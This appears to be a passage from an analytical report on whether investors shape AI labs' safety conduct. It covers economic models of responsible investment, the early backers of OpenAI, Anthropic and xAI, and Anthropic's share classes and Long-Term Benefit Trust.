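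Anthropic's co-founders are in the Bronfmans' position. Each had a stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a safety decision that cut the company's value by 1% would cost each of them about $200 million, while a small shareholder would hardly notice the loss. The co-founders may well accept such a loss, but that depends on how strong their convictions are.

Selling works less well in the model because other investors buy the shares. If a fraction μ of investors refuse to hold firms that do harm, the value of a firm falls from *F* to

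*V* = *F* − μ × *d*

Suppose μ is 0.5%, roughly the early backers' maximum share of Anthropic's funding. With DuPont's figures, the firm's value would fall by $95,000, far less than the $19 million cost of incineration. The model also implies that the fraction of firms that clean up is smaller than the fraction of investors who sell, so here fewer than one firm in 200 would clean up.

Selling also means giving up profit, which discourages investors from doing it. If every firm faced DuPont's costs, nobody would sell unless some investors had a λ of at least 0.04. Sellers would also be tempted to buy back into the more profitable firms once other firms had cleaned up. Selling is a better strategy than voting only when most shareholders are purely selfish, because that majority would vote against prevention.

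Some of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. It assumes everyone knows *h* and *d*, but there is no agreed figure for the harm from a powerful AI model. It also gives shareholders a binding vote, but Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect pressure from shareholders can write the company's charter to resist it, for example with two classes of voting stock. Anthropic and SpaceX both have arrangements that give some holders extra votes. Such arrangements also protect a cautious company from a hostile takeover, which the model treats as a threat to responsible firms. Suppose a firm is worth $90 a share if it behaves well and $100 if it doesn't. A selfish bidder can offer $95 and announce that anyone who holds out will get only $92 if the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder does best by selling, even if most of them would have voted against the bid.

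The most important mismatch is that the firms in the model raise no new money when investors sell. An AI developer that raises money every year is vulnerable if investors refuse to fund it, and the model leaves this out.

### How far selling raises the cost of capital

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have argued that divestment hardly changes a company's cost of capital. Standard portfolio theory, in which investors weigh expected return against risk, shows why. When some investors refuse to hold a group of shares, the others have to hold more of them and want a higher return for the added risk. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market, then

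extra return = *P* × [μ / (1 − μ)] × *w* × (1 − ρ²)

Here *P* is the return investors expect from shares above that of safe assets, and μ is the fraction of investors, by wealth, who refuse to hold the shunned shares. The shunned companies make up a fraction *w* of the market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. A high correlation makes the effect smaller because the remaining investors can offset the extra risk by holding less of similar shares.

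Suppose *P* is 5%, μ is 0.5%, *w* is 5% and ρ is 0.8. The extra return is 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.36, or about 0.00045 percentage points. A company raising $10 billion would have to offer investors about $45,000 more a year. Even if a fifth of investors refused to hold the shares, the cost would be only $2.25 million a year. Consistent with such small effects, Broccardo and colleagues report that Berk and van Binsbergen detected no change in value when firms joined or left a leading index of socially responsible US companies.

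The formula describes a public market with many willing buyers. A start-up may have only a handful of possible funders, and if one of them declines to invest, it may not get the money at any price. We can therefore learn something from the calculation about small shareholders in Anthropic after its listing, but very little about Tallinn or Bankman-Fried in 2021 and 2022.

### When responsible money changes what a company does

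In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) asked when a responsible fund can reduce the harm companies do, even if ordinary investors will supply unlimited money to any project that pays the market return. For example, a hypothetical AI project costs $100 million, and its founders can choose between two plans. To keep the sums simple, the market return is zero, so ordinary investors only want their $100 million back.

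| | Revenue | Founders' profit | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty plan | $120 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Careful plan | $110 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Founders who care only about profit choose the hasty plan. A responsible fund can offer them $100 million for the careful plan and ask for only $90 million back. The founders still make $20 million, while the fund loses $10 million and prevents $40 million of harm.

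Many funds could not make this offer. A fund that must earn the market return can't accept the loss. A fund that counts only the harm done by companies it owns would also stay out, because investing would add $10 million of harm to its record. Oehmke and Opp find that a fund can have an impact only if its mandate lets it accept lower returns in exchange for lower social costs, compared with what would happen if it did not invest. An earlier version of the paper, by Opp and Oehmke, calls this a broad mandate.

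If the founders would have chosen the careful plan anyway, the same deal costs the fund $10 million and prevents nothing. This matters when responsible money is scarce, and Oehmke and Opp derive an index for ranking possible investments in that case. But funding careful founders can still help if they can't raise enough elsewhere, because it lets them expand careful production. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, society gains most when both responsible and profit-seeking investors are present.

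Anthropic's first backers fit this last case best. Its founders were already worried about safety, so the money probably expanded their work more than it changed how they did it. Whether that reduced the total risk depends on the effect on other labs, which the example doesn't cover. A larger careful lab may take business from careless ones, but it may also push them to move faster.

### Matching without influence

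Investors and companies choose each other. Two-sided matching theory, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, describes such markets. A set of pairings is stable if no investor and company would both prefer each other to their current partners.

Suppose a careful lab has a safety score of 60 and a fast lab has a score of 40, whoever funds them. A safety-motivated backer prefers the careful lab, a venture firm prefers the fast one, and each lab prefers the investor who shares its aims. If the venture firm funded the careful lab, that lab and the safety-motivated backer would both want to leave their partners for each other. The only stable result is that the safety-motivated backer funds the careful lab and the venture firm funds the fast one. An outsider would then see that the lab with safety-motivated funding scores 20 points higher, even though the investors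 did not cause the difference.

Telling selection apart from influence requires a case where a company's investors change for reasons unrelated to its conduct. FTX's bankruptcy came close, because it forced the sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic. If the stake gave FTX no influence, the sale should not have changed Anthropic's conduct.

Matching also explains less when the same investors back competing companies. Nvidia, MGX and Sequoia have each invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so their presence can't explain why one of these companies is more careful than another, unless they have different rights in each company or one company needs them more.

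### Bargaining power and the next round

How much a company needs an investor depends on its other options. Suppose a lab's founders value the company at $100 billion if a funding round closes on ordinary terms and at $60 billion if the round fails. An investor will join only if the lab releases a model early, which the founders regard as a loss of $15 billion. If they have no other offer, they accept, because $85 billion is better than $60 billion. If a second investor offers the same money without this condition but at a slightly worse price, so that the founders value the company at $95 billion, they turn down the first investor.

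A company's bargaining position weakens as its cash runs out, so OpenAI, with its large losses, has more reason than Anthropic to accept an investor's conditions. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026, plus the proceeds of its listing, are about three and a half times the purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027.

A company with weak bargaining power responds to whichever investors it needs, and those investors may want more caution or less. At Anthropic, this dependence favoured safety-motivated backers in 2021 and 2022, and cloud companies and sovereign funds later.

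Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that AI companies can't slow down because of how they are funded. They point to Anthropic's computing agreements, which The Information estimated at up to $517 billion over eleven months. They write that investors have bet on speed and can't take back what the companies have already built. They offer no model or test for this claim, and they don't separate money already invested from money a company still has to raise. Shareholders who have already paid can't withdraw their cash, which makes a company freer to ignore them. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, firms can afford to behave well only after they have covered their setup costs. Before then, founders with no wealth of their own can't finance a firm if behaving responsibly lowers its value.

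Purchase commitments do create pressure, though, because Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers a minimum amount no matter how little computing power it uses. A delayed release therefore reduces its revenue but not these bills.

### A simulation with artificial funders

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a media outlet, a regulator, 51 groups of customers and four types of funder. Each run covers 40 simulated months. The developers', regulator's and funders' decisions are made by language models in one version and by fixed rules in another.

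The researchers gave the language models a short description of each funder's role. The venture capital firm invests for returns, the corporate investor wants commercial ties with several developers, the government funder puts safety first and tries to prevent one company from dominating, and the foundation supports long-term research and social benefit. Each month the funders see test scores, market shares, safety incidents, news headlines and one another's investments before dividing up their money. They can't see how much each developer spends on safety.

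In the fixed-rule version, the venture and corporate funders both favour developers with few incidents and good press. The venture funder also looks for a fast-growing market share, while the corporate funder prefers a share that is already large. The government funder and the foundation have different missions but share one formula, (1 − incident rate) × growth in market share.

The main experiment varied the tests but kept the same funders throughout, so it gives no estimate of how the type of funder affects safety. When the evaluator kept its test questions and scoring weights private, the gap between a developer's scores and its customers' satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 tests and widened on the other three. In a single run of the simulation, the researchers inserted a news story about a cheap new open model, and a corporate funder repeated the story's phrase "efficiency over scale" when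 it explained why it wanted to back that model's developer. This shows only that the news reached the funder's reasoning.

Even an experiment that varied the funders would be weak evidence about real ones. A language model that funds safe developers after being told to put safety first is following its instructions. Language models are also trained on many descriptions of how venture capitalists and foundations supposedly behave, and may reproduce the stereotype. The simulated funders have no votes, board seats or contracts, and developers never learn why they received money, so a funder has almost no way to enforce anything. Differences in conduct are also partly built in, because the developer modelled on Anthropic starts with 30% of its budget on safety and the one modelled on OpenAI starts with 15%. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and they say the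 assumption that funding follows scores and media sentiment lacks direct empirical support.

### What each claim predicts

We can use these models to decide what to look for in the records of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but some observations fit several claims. For example, an investor who never objects may agree with the company, lack the power to change anything, or have a veto so strong that managers avoid proposing anything the investor would block. The most useful evidence therefore comes from decisions on which the investor and the company wanted different things.

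| Claim | Contracts | Interventions | Timing | Comparisons between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Safety terms reflect what the founders already wanted | Few, because investors who disagree stay away | Caution comes before the money and continues after the backers leave | Careful companies have safety-motivated backers, but the gap disappears among companies whose founders had similar intentions |
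| Enforcement | Safety-motivated backers have votes, vetoes or conditions they can use | An investor objects and the company becomes more careful | Conduct improves when these backers gain power and slips when they lose it | With similar founders, companies are more careful where these backers have more power |
| Erosion | Funding depends on growth or revenue, or the company drops safety commitments to obtain it | Investors press for speed, or managers cut safeguards before anyone asks | Safeguards weaken around funding rounds, especially when cash is short | With similar founders, companies that need new money most are the least careful |
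| No influence | Investors lack useful rights or leave them unused | Investors make no demands, or the company refuses them | Conduct changes after rivals' releases, new laws or accidents, whoever is investing | The type of funder says nothing about conduct once founders and competition are taken into account |

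## How founders and early backers chose each other

If selection explains why cautious labs have cautious funders, the founders should have been concerned about AI risk before they received the money, and both sides should have had a real choice. Grant documents, interviews and a leaked staff message partly show how they chose. Most of this evidence comes from the founders and funders, who had reasons to present their motives favorably.

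### OpenAI's first donors

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and argued that this freedom would help its researchers focus on benefiting people. The founders evidently thought that investors could change what a lab does, and they asked for donations partly to avoid that. Founders who choose their funders carefully may do so because they fear that investors will erode the mission, so evidence of selection doesn't count against the claims that funders enforce or erode it.

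The first donors included Musk, Altman, Thiel and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, as well as Amazon's cloud business and the Indian technology company Infosys. The announcement didn't give any donor's individual reasons for contributing, so most of these donors don't meet the definition of a safety-motivated backer.

Musk has a better claim than the others to have backed OpenAI out of concern for safety. Eleven months before its launch, he had announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described OpenAI's purpose as preventing "an AI superpower takeover". In interviews in 2023, Musk said he had wanted a counterweight to Google because its co-founder Larry Page did not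 take AI safety seriously enough. Musk founded a competitor to OpenAI and Google that year, so there is reason to treat his account with care. But the donation shows that he was already concerned about AI safety before OpenAI launched.

OpenAI's launch announcement exists in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it on the Future of Life Institute's website on launch day. That copy says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" from that sentence. OpenAI may have edited the text or issued two versions from the start. The word concerns a point on which OpenAI and its next big donor disagreed.

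### Open Philanthropy's grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which explains its $30 million grant to OpenAI, acknowledges that the two initially disagreed about spreading AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, for example if labs needed to keep a major breakthrough secure to prevent misuse. By 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to the funder's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

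The funder's own words describe selection, but OpenAI had moved towards Open Philanthropy's position before the grant. Its leaders may have changed their minds independently, or people at Open Philanthropy may have persuaded them. They may also have wanted to appeal to a possible donor, and the order of events is consistent with all three explanations.

Open Philanthropy chose a lab whose leaders it agreed with, and it also wanted the grant to give it influence over what they did. It wrote that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on the work it would fund. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), studies of future policy problems and good basic research.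 When deciding whether to renew the grant, Open Philanthropy would consider whether OpenAI was reducing the risks of AI and whether its own involvement was helping.

Open Philanthropy wanted more than shared values. It was looking for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. A small, very cautious lab that stayed behind the leaders would not have qualified, so the grant was partly a bet on which lab would be important.

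Accounts of what OpenAI wanted from the deal differ. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger grant in reply. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion among effective altruists, recalled that Altman had treated the seat as a friendly invitation and wasn't desperate for the money. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, so what it gained from the grant was an endorsement.

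Hoffman's premise was reasonable while OpenAI could still expect the $1 billion its donors had promised, but the grant turned out to be nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received. The endorsement may still have been valuable, especially since, by Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

### Why personal ties suggest a common cause

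Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties may have affected the choice of grantee. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely on the views of its technical advisors, though it also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations.

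Such ties make it harder to tell whether mission and money affected each other. People who live together and read the same arguments may all come to believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Some then join a lab and push it to take the danger seriously, while others fund labs that seem to do so. In that case, the shared belief causes both the mission and the grant. Amodei and Christiano would presumably have been just as worried if Karnofsky had never made the grant.

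But friends also influence each other. Karnofsky could argue with Amodei at home whether or not he had a board seat. Comparing OpenAI's conduct before and after the March 2017 grant could miss such influence, because it may have begun earlier. The ties therefore make selection more plausible, but they also make influence harder to rule out.

### Anthropic's first investors

Four years later, Dario and Daniela Amodei were running Anthropic. Dario had been concerned about safety since before he left OpenAI. In a conversation between the co-founders that Anthropic published, he recalled writing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research paper on how AI systems can cause accidents, while he was at Google. The paper is stronger evidence of this concern than anyone's memory of why they left OpenAI, because he wrote it years before Anthropic had investors to impress.

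The founders also had little to show an investor who cared only about returns. Amodei admits in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) that at the start they had no idea how they would make money. Venture firms sometimes fund such companies, especially if the team is well known, so the founders might still have found ordinary investors.

According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Jaan Tallinn had been worried about AI since 2009, when he spent four hours talking to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He met Amodei through Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI. He later offered to fund safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei and others there regularly, but in the end gave OpenAI nothing. When he heard Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately.

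Tallinn's investment is consistent with selection, since he already knew the founder, passed over the lab the founder was leaving and then funded the new one. But he also had an idea of how his money would help, telling Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care".

Tallinn's strategy depends on the erosion claim. Suppose a lab wants $100 million and venture firms would have supplied all of it. If Tallinn invests $30 million, the venture firms invest $70 million and can put the other $30 million into another lab. This makes the first lab safer only if the venture firms would have made it less careful. If investors have no effect on conduct, he has only changed who funds which lab. And if the lab couldn't have raised the $30 million elsewhere, he hasn't displaced any venture money and has helped a new competitor grow.

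Tallinn was glad to have a lab focused on safety, but he also saw Anthropic as "proliferation" that might speed up the race. By April 2023 he had concluded that his plan had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not joined Musk in signing that spring's pause letter, and he complained of a gap between their private concern and their public behaviour. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, and he said it had held back its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns, but he questioned whether anyone should be building such systems.

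Dustin Moskovitz's reasons for investing in Anthropic are less clear. A CNBC report republished by Newsio describes him as both optimistic about AI and worried about the damage it could do. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but that was two years after he invested. The earlier record is more useful, because Open Philanthropy, which he funded, had already made AI risk one of its priorities when it gave OpenAI the 2017 grant.

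Moskovitz also had business links to the industry. Altman had invested in his software company, Asana, in 2016, and both men invested in the nuclear fusion company Helion in 2021, the year Moskovitz backed Anthropic. He had ties to people at both labs, and a mixture of concern and commercial interest would explain his investment in Anthropic at least as well as concern alone.

**Sam Bankman-Fried** was by far Anthropic's largest early backer, but we mostly have to infer his motive. Wiblin, introducing an interview for the careers website 80,000 Hours, called him the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and to projects meant to help people in the distant future. The website withdrew its endorsement when FTX collapsed. Anthropic's founders met him through effective altruism, according to Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor*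 (2024), another republished CNBC report.

His connections make a safety motive likely, but they don't show that he gave AI risk as a reason for this investment. He may also have expected the shares to make money for his other causes. On a strict reading of the definition, he is therefore not a proven safety-motivated backer, although he provided most of Anthropic's early money. He was in the same social circle as the founders, as we would expect if that circle was the common cause.

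The circle included Anthropic's staff as well as its investors. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post critical of the company, lists many early and senior employees who identified as effective altruists or had worked for effective altruist organisations. If these people shaped Anthropic's testing and release decisions, the company could have acted cautiously regardless of who owned its shares.

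### Saudi money and the sale of FTX's shares

Founders can also select investors by refusing some. In early 2024, when FTX's bankrupt estate was selling its 8% stake in Anthropic, the founders told the bankers they would not accept Saudi buyers. One of CNBC's sources, in the report republished by Newsio, said the reason was national security. The founders weren't running the sale, but they could challenge a proposed buyer, a right that The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* also mentions.

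The shares had no votes, so a Saudi fund couldn't have outvoted the founders. They may have worried instead about its informal influence, its access to technology with military uses, or how the sale would look. They didn't plan to object to Mubadala, a sovereign fund from the United Arab Emirates, so they weren't refusing all money from authoritarian governments.

The refusal also cost Anthropic very little. The stake was worth about $1.5 billion at the sale's valuation of $18.4 billion, but the proceeds were going to FTX's customers, so they bore the loss if excluding the Saudis lowered the price. Several other funds also wanted to buy. The episode shows that the founders had preferences about who owned their company, but not how much they would give up for them.

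### The 2025 message on Gulf money

Amodei faced a choice with more money at stake in July 2025, when Anthropic was looking for new capital. In a leaked Slack message to staff, he wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his main argument, which was that the Middle East had, by his estimate, $100 billion or more to invest, and that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without access to it. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

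This argument works as a case for safety only if the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading labs. Someone who thinks another well-funded lab makes the race more dangerous, as Tallinn feared, would draw the opposite conclusion. A company could also use the argument to justify taking money from almost anyone as the cost of staying at the frontier rises.

Critics focused on the inconsistency. Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states. Newsio's *Anthropic in talks to raise fresh capital at 170 billion valuation* (2025) noted that he had also warned about giving such states "soft power", which here means influence without formal rights, such as a company's wish to keep a large investor happy before the next round. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the change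 an "ethical reversal", and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with the company's claim to put safety first.

Anthropic's position did change, but less than these critics suggest. Sixteen months earlier, it had been willing to let an Emirati fund buy FTX's shares, and Amodei's message concerned the Emirates and Qatar, not Saudi Arabia. This time, Anthropic itself would ask for the money and depend on getting it.

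Funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi invested in Anthropic's next two rounds, but we can't tell whether the company needed their money. It also raised large sums from other investors, though Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how easy raising that money would be.

The message is good evidence of how the founders chose investors because Amodei wrote it for his staff, and it made the company look worse when it leaked. It shows that Anthropic's founders became less selective as they needed more capital. It doesn't show whether the company's safety conduct got worse, because taking Qatari money might make a later release decision less cautious or might pay for more safety research.

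### xAI's investors

Several investors in xAI's first large round, including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Prince Alwaleed, had also backed Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. xAI said it would use the money to bring its first products to market, build computing infrastructure and speed up research. None of the main investors appears to have given AI risk as a reason for investing.

These investors seem to have chosen Musk himself, having backed him before and hoping to profit from doing so again. That is still selection, but on a different basis from Tallinn's choice of Amodei.

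The contrast is clearer for Saudi money, where the founders' choices differed more than the investors' did. In 2024, Anthropic's founders turned down Saudi buyers, while xAI took money from Prince Alwaleed. xAI later took Saudi state money through Humain. But Anthropic's objection was about national security, so the contrast doesn't show that Saudi investors avoid careful labs, or that such labs always turn them down.

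### How far to trust stated motives

Founders have practical reasons to talk about safety, whatever they believe. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist and podcaster Stephen Hsu, Tallinn argued that many talented AI researchers take the risks seriously, so a leader who acknowledges those risks has more legitimacy with staff and finds it easier to hire. Tallinn believed that many lab leaders were sincere, but a leader who only wanted to hire good researchers would say much the same thing.

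Official announcements are even less useful. When Anthropic announced its first round in 2021, Amodei said he was thrilled to be working with "investors that support us in this mission". Two years later, when the investors included Spark Capital, Google and Salesforce's venture arm, Anthropic quoted him as thrilled that they were "supporting Anthropic's mission". He used almost the same wording for a donor worried about extinction and a cloud company that sold computing power, so we can't infer from it which kind of investor cared about safety. Even Open Philanthropy, whose explanation of its grant to OpenAI was unusually frank, sent the text to OpenAI staff for review before publishing it.

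People may also give different reasons for the same decision at different times. In 2023 Tallinn said he had wanted someone he trusted to represent his concerns on Anthropic's board instead of joining it himself, and had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2026 he told Hsu he had turned down a board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Both reasons could be true, but only the first suggests that he wanted to influence Anthropic through its board. Someone who heard only the second would underestimate his interest in enforcement.

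Evidence from before the investments is more reliable. Amodei's safety paper, Musk's 2015 donation and Open Philanthropy's early work on AI risk all show concern about AI safety that predates the funding it might explain. But this evidence can't show how Anthropic would have behaved if venture capitalists had funded it from the start.

When Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to hold back Mythos, Tallinn said he had played no direct part and that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew. He didn't think he could make any AI company do something it didn't want to do. His answer is fairly credible, because he admired the decision and had little reason to understate his part in it. But he was describing his influence in 2026, not in 2021, when he led the company's only funding round.

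## What charters and contracts let investors do

Anthropic's charter, the legal document that sets out its shareholders' rights, gives outside investors almost no power to force or block a decision, which supports Tallinn's doubts about his influence. OpenAI's investors had more leverage because they attached conditions to money the company needed. Musk's control of xAI left its other investors little say.

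### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Companies that want to limit investors' votes usually create two classes of shares. Anthropic has five, and NDTV Profit and thezvi describe what each does.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders, staff and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, and a charitable fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
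| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with one restriction | No |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the votes on these matters. The seven co-founders control the rest through Founder LLC.

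The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews, summarising the final prospectus, explains that its weight changes with the number of Class A votes. If there are *A* of those, the Class F share carries

*A* × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 × *A*

With 9 billion Class A votes, for example, the founders' one share would carry about 9.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would gain slightly more than a billion votes. An investor who bought all 9 billion Class A shares at the offer price would spend about $750 billion, and the founders could still outvote that investor in every general vote.

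Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, so four of them can direct the 50.1%. Dario Amodei can't do so alone. If the founders fail to reach a majority, as could happen if one left and the other six split evenly, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Public shareholders would then decide the matter.

The founders' control ends some time after fewer than three of them remain. Libnanews reports that the number must stay below three for 90 days, and that Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking back the share without payment, about 18 months in total. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a Los Angeles Times column on the earlier public filing, puts the period at about three years.

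Public shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but only a few at a time. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article in The Standard, the board would split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. An investor who won every election would need up to three annual meetings to replace all the directors that shareholders elect.

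### The trust and the seventh director

Anthropic's founders and lawyers designed the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by the company's outside counsel on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, traces it to the founders' commitment to social good and their belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The safety terms reflect what the founders already wanted, as the selection claim predicts.

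Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its special share at the close of the Series C round in May 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's right to choose directors would grow with time and with the money the company raised, until it covered a majority of the board. The charter set the last increase for eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or for May 2027 if that came sooner. The trust would therefore gain power as commercial investors arrived, which was a sensible guard against erosion of the company's mission.

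The trust was slow to use its power to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. It appears to have gained that right in November 2024, but its appointees became a majority only in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to Anthropic. In the meantime, Anthropic raised $16.5 billion in its Series E and F rounds.

In 2023, Series C and later investors also received the right to fill a board seat. Muehlhauser, the director Tallinn had argued for, served until 2024. For a time, a venture firm and the safety-motivated backers each had someone on the board who was likely to share their views, though neither director could decide anything alone.

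Accounts of the current board seem to disagree about who chooses the seventh director. NPR reports that the trust appoints four of the seven. An Associated Press article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación says that the trust elects three directly and that shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

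The two counts are compatible. According to the prospectus, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority, and the word "generally" allows for an exception. The trust nominally has four seats, but it needs the founders' agreement to fill one of them.

The founders' influence over the committee also depends on an exemption from Nasdaq's rule that nominating committees be independent. The exemption covers any "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies as one because the trust can elect most of its board. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. Her place there gives her a say over the trust's fourth seat.

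### If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model and the founders want to release it. The trust's three directors want two more months of tests, but the three directors whom the founders can elect want to go ahead, so the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

| Seventh director | Board vote | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the trust's three | 4–3 for delay | The board orders a delay |
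| Agrees with the founders' three | 4–3 against delay | The release goes ahead |
| Seat is empty | 3–3 | No order to delay, so management's plan stands |

If the board votes for a delay, the founders can use their 50.1% to replace the three directors whom shareholders elect, but that doesn't change the outcome. The board, unlike the trust, can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the delay.

If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust can do little. It can replace its own three directors, but it already has their votes. It needs the nominating committee's consent to remove the seventh.

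An empty seat also favours the founders. They run the company, so they can go ahead with the release without a board majority unless the company's rules require one for it. The committee could therefore help them by refusing to approve a nominee. If the founders wanted the delay and the trust didn't, the founders could postpone the release themselves, and the trust would need four votes to overrule them.

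Real directors may not vote so predictably. Directors whom the trust chooses must still exercise independent judgement and consider shareholders' interests. Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the trust can't determine the everyday decisions of its directors or management. If it disagrees with them, it has to go through the effort of removing directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

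Anthropic had reasons to keep the trust's powers limited. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them it couldn't. A company spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Investors evidently found this limit reassuring. But Anthropic had created the trust before Altman's dismissal, so their worry about it can't explain the original design.

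### Who can end the trust

If the founders dislike a board majority, they can try to abolish the trust. Accounts differ on what this requires, apparently because Anthropic changed the rules for its listing.

Before the listing, the power belonged to shareholders more generally. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Longterm Wiki, which uses an AI model to check its entries, lists 85% of the voting power as one of two possible thresholds for changing the trust's terms. If the 85% figure is right, holders of more than 15% of the votes could have blocked a change, so the founders and a few allies could probably have protected the trust from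 other investors.

Since the listing, ending the trust has required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Outside investors can no longer end the trust without the founders, and any one founder can prevent it from being ended.

It is unclear from NPR's description whether the Class F share counts towards the shareholder majority. If it did, seven founders voting together would already have 50.1%, and the second requirement would add nothing. But thezvi thinks the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, which suggests that the Class F share alone isn't enough. Employees can vote their Class E shares on certain special matters, and overruling the trust is probably one of them.

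Roberto Tallarita makes the same point as a criticism. He told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control rights in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for more tests. Both groups own a lot of stock and would gain from a profitable release.

Two features of the rules weaken his objection. The founders must be unanimous, and they include people who left OpenAI over safety. Class E votes also depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have given up the most personal wealth. But employees who have pledged shares to charity may still want those shares to be worth as much as possible.

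In its filing, Anthropic defends the founders' voting power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", Reuters reported. It defends the trust on the grounds that the trustees have little exposure to the company's financial performance, which should leave them free to put safety ahead of revenue. Both are reasonable arguments for insulating the company from investors, but neither settles who should prevail when the founders and the trustees disagree. The Los Angeles Times column called that one of the murkier parts of the arrangement.

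The trustees may also lack the expertise to challenge the founders about a model. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, works in global health. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### Amazon, Google and the limits on their stakes

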